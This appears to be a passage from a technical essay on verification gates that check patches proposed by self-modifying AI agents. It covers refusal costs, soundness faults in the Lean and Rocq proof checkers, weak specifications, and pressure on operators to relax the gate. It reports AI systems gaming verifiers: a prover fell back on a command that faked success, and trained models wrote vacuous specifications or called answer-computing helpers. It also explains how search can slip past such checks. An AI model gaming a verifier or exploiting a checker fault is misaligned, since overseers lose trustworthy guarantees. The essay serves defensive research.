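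A gate that requires proofs can also fail without an error message. If a faulty setting made every proof attempt time out, the gate would reject every patch, and its operator might conclude that the patches were hard to verify. If someone accidentally left the specification empty, the gate would approve every patch. Designers can check for both faults by submitting patches whose correct verdict they already know. In the bounds check, for example, variant A should pass as written and fail without the line that limits `last` to 99. Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested LARK in a similar way with 42 faulty kernels. These tests can reveal that a gate has stopped working, but passing them does not prove that the gate is sound.

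### Useful changes that a gate refuses

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) counted how many useful changes a gate refused. For each of 600 tasks, a language model proposed one change to an agent's settings, tools or supporting software. It also had to supply a program to undo the change. The gate tried each change and its reversal in two groups of 20 hidden situations, and required the reversal to restore the original state in at least 19 of each group.

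| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Useful and accepted | 281 |
| Useful, but reversal failed | 197 |
| Did not achieve its purpose | 122 |

The gate refused 197 of 478 useful changes, or 41 percent. Most of these refusals were avoidable. The model had to write its reversals in a language that covered only settings, prompts, tools and routing. A reference program with access to privileged information could use that language to write acceptable reversals for only 48 of the 197 changes. When Sah and colleagues extended the language to cover files, network connections and the order of operations, the program could write them for 191.

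The model benefited from the richer language too. It repaired 142 of the 143 changes that the reference program could reverse only in that language. Of the 48 that the original language could handle, it repaired none when given general error messages and 38 when told in detail what its reversal had failed to restore. A gate based on proofs might also lose many useful patches because its language is too limited or its messages too vague. Sah and colleagues tested reversals instead of proving them correct. They also judged the 600 changes separately, so their trial does not measure how refusals affect a series of changes that build on one another.

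*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents write new tools as statically checked Lean programs. Every operation that reaches files, the network or a language model requires a token, and a program's type lists the tokens it needs. Lean's type checker enforces that list, and an agent cannot give its tools more authority than the agent already has. Eisenach and colleagues proved several properties of the checks, including that a file tool cannot name a path leading out of the agent's permitted directories, although the system must still check links between files at run time. The type check limits what a new tool can reach but does not establish that the tool gives correct answers.

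### The missing experiment

None of the trials described here put a sound three-valued analyzer in front of an open-ended self-modifying agent and plotted the agent's capability against how often the analyzer returned "unknown". The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Lean agents build on their own changes without proving anything about the new code. SEVerA proves properties of new agents, but a fixed planner writes those agents. L3M combines self-extension with a static check, but its evaluation covers how useful the tools are and the overhead of reviewing risky actions.

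An experimenter could begin by running a verifier on the patches from an earlier ungated run. This would take little effort and show how often the verifier returns "unknown", but it would not show how a proposer adapts to refusals. The Darwin Gödel Machine's patches are also in Python, which has no precise written definition. A full trial would work better with an agent, such as one of SEVerA's, whose tools are written in a language designed for verification.

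The specification should be fixed before the trial begins. It could require, for example, that the agent write only inside its working directory and that every tool record its real output. The experimenter would then run the same agent, with the same model and computing budget, under several conditions:

| Condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Verifier records verdicts but blocks nothing | Capability without a gate |
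| Verifier explains its verdicts but blocks nothing | Benefit of the explanations alone |
| Gate refuses unproved patches without explanation | Cost of the refusals |
| Gate refuses unproved patches and explains why | Capability when the proposer can revise |
| Patches refused at random, at the same rate as the gate | Whether the gate blocks unusually valuable patches |

The experimenter would repeat the gated conditions with different time limits and analyses to vary how often the verifier returns "unknown". For each run, they would plot the final agent's score on held-out tasks against the rate of "unknown" verdicts, and report separately how often run-time checks stopped the agent or replaced its output.

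To estimate the missed-safe rate, the experimenter could use experts or a much longer proof search to determine whether a sample of the undecided patches is safe. The experimenter should also mix in patches known to be safe or unsafe throughout the trial, to detect whether the gate stops working partway through.

If the rate of "unknown" verdicts rose over time while the verifier blocked nothing, the search would be drifting towards code that is harder to verify. A gate might slow this drift because the proposer would learn which forms pass. The log should group all versions of the same idea so that resubmissions do not inflate the rate.

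The trial would need several runs under each condition, because refusing a single patch can change the rest of the run. Suppose an agent needs ten successive safe changes to reach its best version, and the gate refuses 20 percent of safe changes. If the refusals are independent and the agent cannot revise its patches, all ten changes pass in only 11 percent of runs. The agent may be able to reach a good version by other routes, but it will do so only in some runs. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. At that speed, five runs under each of the five conditions would take 50 weeks in sequence or two weeks in parallel, not counting repeats with other time limits or analyses.

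## Where search pressure leads

Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence on whether search drifts towards changes the gate cannot judge is piecemeal. The worry combines four claims, and each could be true without the others:

- The best candidates are the hardest to verify.
- Search finds faults in the verifier.
- Search finds gaps in the specification.
- Repeated "unknown" verdicts lead people to loosen the gate.

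If only the first claim is true, the gate remains safe, but the agent loses some of its best changes. The other three claims describe ways an unsafe change could pass the gate.

### The best of a thousand candidates

The exponential model of gains gave the chance that the verifier can prove a random candidate safe, but an agent that searches looks for the best one. As before, assume that every candidate is safe, that gains are exponentially distributed with mean 1, and that the verifier can prove a candidate safe with probability e^(−*kg*), where *g* is the candidate's gain. With *k* = 0.25, it can prove 80 percent of random candidates safe. Now suppose the agent generates 1,000 candidates.

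1. The best of *N* candidates has an average gain of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. For 1,000 candidates, this is about 7.5.
2. The chance of proving a gain of that size is e^(−0.25 × 7.5), or 15 percent. The best gain varies from one search to the next, and averaging over this variation raises the chance to 16 percent.
3. About 800 of the 1,000 candidates are provable. Their gains follow e^(−*g*) × e^(−0.25*g*) = e^(−1.25*g*), which is another exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/1.25 = 0.8.
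4. The best provable candidate therefore has an average gain of 0.8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/800), or about 5.8.

If the agent searches without the gate and submits only its best candidate, it usually gets a refusal, and its average gain is only about 1.15. If it uses the gate during the search, it gets the best provable candidate and gains 5.8 instead of 7.5, a loss of 22 percent. It could do this by submitting candidates from highest score to lowest until one passes. It would get three or four refusals first on average, so most verdicts in the log would be "unknown" even though the agent kept most of the gain.

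A longer search makes the best candidate harder to prove but hardly changes the share of the gain lost to the gate. With a million candidates, the verifier can prove the best one only 3 percent of the time, but the best provable candidate still gains 11.3, compared with 14.4 without a gate. An agent with a gate could match the 7.5 that an agent without one gains from 1,000 candidates by generating about 8,100.

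All of this depends on the assumed link between gain and difficulty of proof. Other links give the same 80 percent for random candidates and very different results for the best:

| Chance of proving a gain of size *g* | Best of 1,000 is provable | Gain of best provable candidate |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−*g*/4): large gains are harder to prove | 16% | 5.8 |
| 0.8 for every candidate | 80% | 7.3 |
| 1 − e^(−4*g*): large gains are easier to prove | nearly 100% | 7.5 |

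The evidence for the first row is thin. *Verified but Vacuous* describes a system based on Claude Opus 4.7 that wrote Dafny programs for three sets of coding tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for the easiest set, 97.2 percent for the next and 92.2 percent for the hardest. Proofs failed more often on harder tasks, but a hard task is not the same as a large gain. Scrivens's robot is a closer match, because its best routes ran near obstacles and left less room for further verified changes. Certified training also gives up accuracy for provability.

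In other cases, the faster program is the one that has been proved. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new version of Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, which Claude wrote and proved consistent. On Lean's main mathematical library, it executes 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel, which has no such proof. LARK likewise proved the faster of two versions of a GPU kernel and failed on the slower one. Settling the question would require measuring both gain and provability for the same long series of patches.

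### A proposer trained on proofs

The link between gain and difficulty could also weaken over time. A proposer rewarded only for proved changes might learn to write its best ideas in provable forms. In the model, reducing *k* from 0.25 to 0.05 would raise the gain of the best provable candidate from 5.8 to 7.1.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained language models on tasks that each supplied a formal specification. The model wrote the program and the annotations the verifier needed. It could run the verifier, read the errors and revise its work for up to 20 turns.

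A reward based only on the verdict would have given almost every early attempt the same score. Ma and colleagues instead gave each attempt between 0 and 1 point, according to the share of required proof steps that the verifier could complete. They fixed the list of steps before the attempt, so the model could not score higher by setting itself easier goals. A complete proof earned 2 more points. A separate audit then looked for cheating and could overrule the verifier:

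| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

The verifier's acceptance rate rose from 66.1 to 93.5 percent on held-out Dafny programs and from 56.3 to 100 percent on a second benchmark built from real Python projects. Training that rewarded only complete proofs reached just 71.0 percent in Dafny, which suggests that a proposer learns much more when the gate's rejections come with explanations. Part of the improvement came from a second model, trained only to write annotations, that helped with each submission. Without it, the Dafny result was 88.7 percent.

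The trained model remained at least as useful. When it also had to repair the Python projects themselves, the share of repairs that passed the projects' hidden tests rose from 59.6 to 72.5 percent.

This is good evidence that a proposer can learn to write provable code, but every task was sure to have a provable solution because Ma and colleagues made the tasks by removing parts of programs that already had proofs. An agent looking for new improvements can't assume that such a solution exists. For the Python projects, the verifier checked a simplified model of the required behavior, not the repaired code itself.

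### Faults in proof checkers

A *proof of falsehood* is a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, that the checker accepts. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including "this patch is safe", so one such proof is enough to defeat a gate. In 2026 a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq. Lean's developers repaired a series of similar faults that summer.

The first repair came on July 22. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found a kernel fault with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where such code could already do damage by simpler means. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

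Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1, whatever the starting number. Both Lean and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the disproof. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a missing check in Lean's kernel, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that this fault did affect comparator.

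In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, De Moura (2026) explains that the false proof relied on two unrelated faults. Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel had left out, but it failed to check something else. Another programmer had independently found nanoda's fault, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. The false proof worked because Kumar had used an older version of nanoda, which accepted the part of the proof that Lean never examined. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

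Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more faults, using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The system found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda rejected every proof that relied on them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from August 21, describes further repairs, including these:

- One of the kernel's internal tests returned "no" when it could not determine the answer, which let a false proof avoid a safeguard. Nanoda accepted this false proof too.
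- To save time, the kernel combined earlier answers about which expressions were equal. Its equality test sometimes failed to recognize equal expressions, so this shortcut made some answers depend on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent used the fault to construct two false proofs, both of which nanoda rejected.
- On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could corrupt the kernel's memory and develop this into a false proof. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime and was not affected.

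*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 repaired three soundness faults found through adversarial testing with AI, including the one in the equality shortcut. De Moura said of the Collatz case that this "is going to keep happening", as quoted on the security list Openwall (2026).

Most of this record comes from people who were looking for faults. It shows that AI systems can defeat a proof checker when asked to, but not how often a proposer would do so while just trying to get its changes accepted. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gives an example from an ordinary proof attempt. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a fairly small model, was working on a problem from the Putnam mathematics competition. When its usual methods failed on one step, its proof fell back on a command that made an old version of Lean report success without a proof. An audit flagged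 the result as a potential exploit, and the proof failed once the fallback was removed.

This example came from a fault in Lean's user interface. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that versions before 4.20.0 could report success even though no finished theorem had passed the kernel. It advises developers to use the strictest available checks when they train models on proofs. If the checker accepts false proofs during training, the model is rewarded for them and learns to produce more.

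### Many attempts and several checkers

Even a very rare fault matters if the agent makes enough attempts. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts one unsafe candidate in a million, and the agent submits a million of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the gate refuses every one is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 0.37.

Suppose a search submits a million unsafe candidates, and the gate has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly accepting each. The chance that at least one gets through is then 63 percent. To reduce it to 1 percent, the gate could wrongly accept only about one unsafe candidate in 100 million.

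Real attempts are not independent. A proposer that resubmits almost the same patch gets few new chances to find a fault, but one that learns from refusals may find one much sooner. If the verifier is sound and the rest of the trusted base has no faults, the error rate is zero and repeated attempts do no harm.

A second checker helps if its faults differ from the first's. If two checkers each wrongly accept one unsafe candidate in a million, independently of each other, both accept the same one once in a trillion attempts. The chance of a failure in a million attempts is then one in a million. But if the second checker also accepts 1 percent of the unsafe candidates that the first accepts, that chance rises to about 1 percent.

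The Collatz proof supports de Moura's case for independent checkers, because it needed two different faults in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. The benefit depends on how independent the checkers are. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the fault in Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Both Lean and nanoda wrongly accepted the August proof, which is another reason not to estimate the chance of a joint failure by simply multiplying the checkers' error rates.

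Paulson was skeptical of the whole approach in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). As of July 30, Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Examples came soon after, when Nanoda rejected the faults that Selsam found.

Paulson mainly proposes making kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz proof exploited a mistake in the code for those rules. Systems such as HOL Light instead derive these types from a few basic axioms. The derivations take a lot of work, but they lie outside the kernel, so a mistake in them cannot make it accept a contradiction. Paulson also considers stored proofs an unnecessary burden on memory. They are worth keeping for a gate, though, because after repairing a faulty checker, the operator can use them to recheck every patch the agent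 has already adopted.

Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs. The kernel that Claude wrote, con-leche, is consistent if the set theory used in its proof is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so a fault in the official kernel could matter only if Claude's proof happened to rely on it. Faults could also remain in the compiler and runtime that con-leche uses. The developers therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the two languages' compilers and runtimes share a fault.

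### Gaps in the specification

Adding more checkers cannot close a gap in the specification. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers has no negative results, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced exact equality with a subtraction of this kind, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true. Of 999,998 even numbers tested, 3 + 3 gave the correct sum for only one.

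Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent, unaware that the code was verified, ran more than 105 million tests on it. The tests found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they found two bugs outside what the agents had proved.

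One bug was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which belongs to the trusted base. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, for which the agents had proved no theorems. This code uses the size stated in an archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual size of the file.

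Nobody had optimized lean-zip against its specification, but *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model against a verifier. The model wrote specifications for existing Dafny programs and earned a reward when the verifier confirmed that the program met the specification. It learned to write specifications so weak that almost any program would meet them. *Re:Form* then added a reward for stronger specifications.

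A gate on self-modification would prevent the proposer from writing the specification, but that is not enough if the specification is weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained with Dafny found such weaknesses in its tasks. Some specifications were so weak that a program could meet them by always returning the same value. Others came with a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Its programs quickly became short and repetitive. The model earned full rewards without writing the intended programs, even though the verifier worked correctly throughout.

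These two experiments give the clearest support for any of the four claims. Ma and colleagues avoided the first problem by comparing each submission's specification with the original, but their audit could not detect a weakness in the original.

AI systems also write weak specifications without any training pressure. *Verified but Vacuous* reports an extreme case in which 94.7 percent of the accepted Dafny programs for the easiest tasks had no condition on their output, and only 1.9 percent had a condition that referred to a definition in the specification. The model was following an example prompt that contained no such condition, so these figures reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

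A second system in the same study had to tie every proof to its specification. Hidden tests still found errors in 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11 percent) on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (15 percent) on another. Problems in the specifications probably caused many of these failures, but mistakes in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could have caused some.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) shows how small such a mistake can be. One task required pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition that excluded only pairs in which both numbers were even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

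Reading the specification can be a large job. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released that autumn. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The post also discusses Axiom's computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, in which the definitions needed to understand the theorem take up about 5,600 lines. A specification for an agent's file access would be much shorter, but one for its wider behavior might not be.

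Strong provers can help find these mistakes. When Sosso and colleagues gave AI provers tasks from two benchmarks of verified programs, the provers exposed 23 faulty entries, nine of which needed corrections to the logic of the specification. One prover, Aristotle, found errors by trying to prove the opposite of each statement, while Claude Code described the problems in words and sometimes proposed corrections. An agent could do the same for its gate, provided its reward did not depend on leaving the gate's mistakes unfixed.

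AI review can miss errors. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements in a library of statistical theory that survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept reporting that it could not finish the proofs and suggested larger and larger changes to them. A person eventually found counterexamples to the statements. The researchers recommend rechecking a statement whenever its proof keeps failing. A gate's operator could apply the same rule to patches that repeatedly receive "unknown".

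### Pressure to relax the gate

People can respond to repeated "unknown" verdicts by giving the verifier more time, which does not weaken the guarantee. Linux's developers did something similar when they raised the eBPF verifier's instruction limit. The guarantee does weaken if people exempt a patch, shorten the specification or trust a component that the gate used to check.

Verification tools offer many ways to bypass or weaken their checks. Dafny has commands that skip a proof or accept a statement as an axiom. Lean has a command that lets compiled code settle a calculation, which is faster but requires trusting the whole compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that known compiler faults have made it possible to prove false statements with this command. Lean's new checking tool runs inside a sandbox that users can turn off, though the option's name warns against it.

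People have also given up some checking to save time. Sengupta left the gate on prompts and tools out of SEA's live runs. Lean's developers did this accidentally, because they did not know that the shortcut their kernel used to compare expressions made it unsound.

The size of proofs creates similar pressure. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and attempts to compile it, described in Xena, ran out of memory until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says that another project has more than 50 million lines and that the current method of using external checkers does not scale to projects of this size. The largest proofs, which people are least able to read, may therefore get the fewest independent checks.

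These cases support the fourth claim only indirectly, because the pressure in all of them came from cost rather than from a long series of "unknown" verdicts. eBPF programmers mostly changed their programs to satisfy the verifier. Lean's developers responded to the faults of 2026 by making their checks stricter.

Still, a few exemptions could do more damage than a rare fault in the checker. In the earlier example with 1,000 proposed patches, 80 safe and 200 unsafe ones remained unproved. An operator who approved 14 of these 280 at random would let in about ten unsafe patches. Choosing the 14 with the best benchmark scores might be no safer, since some patches could score well because of behavior that the specification forbids.
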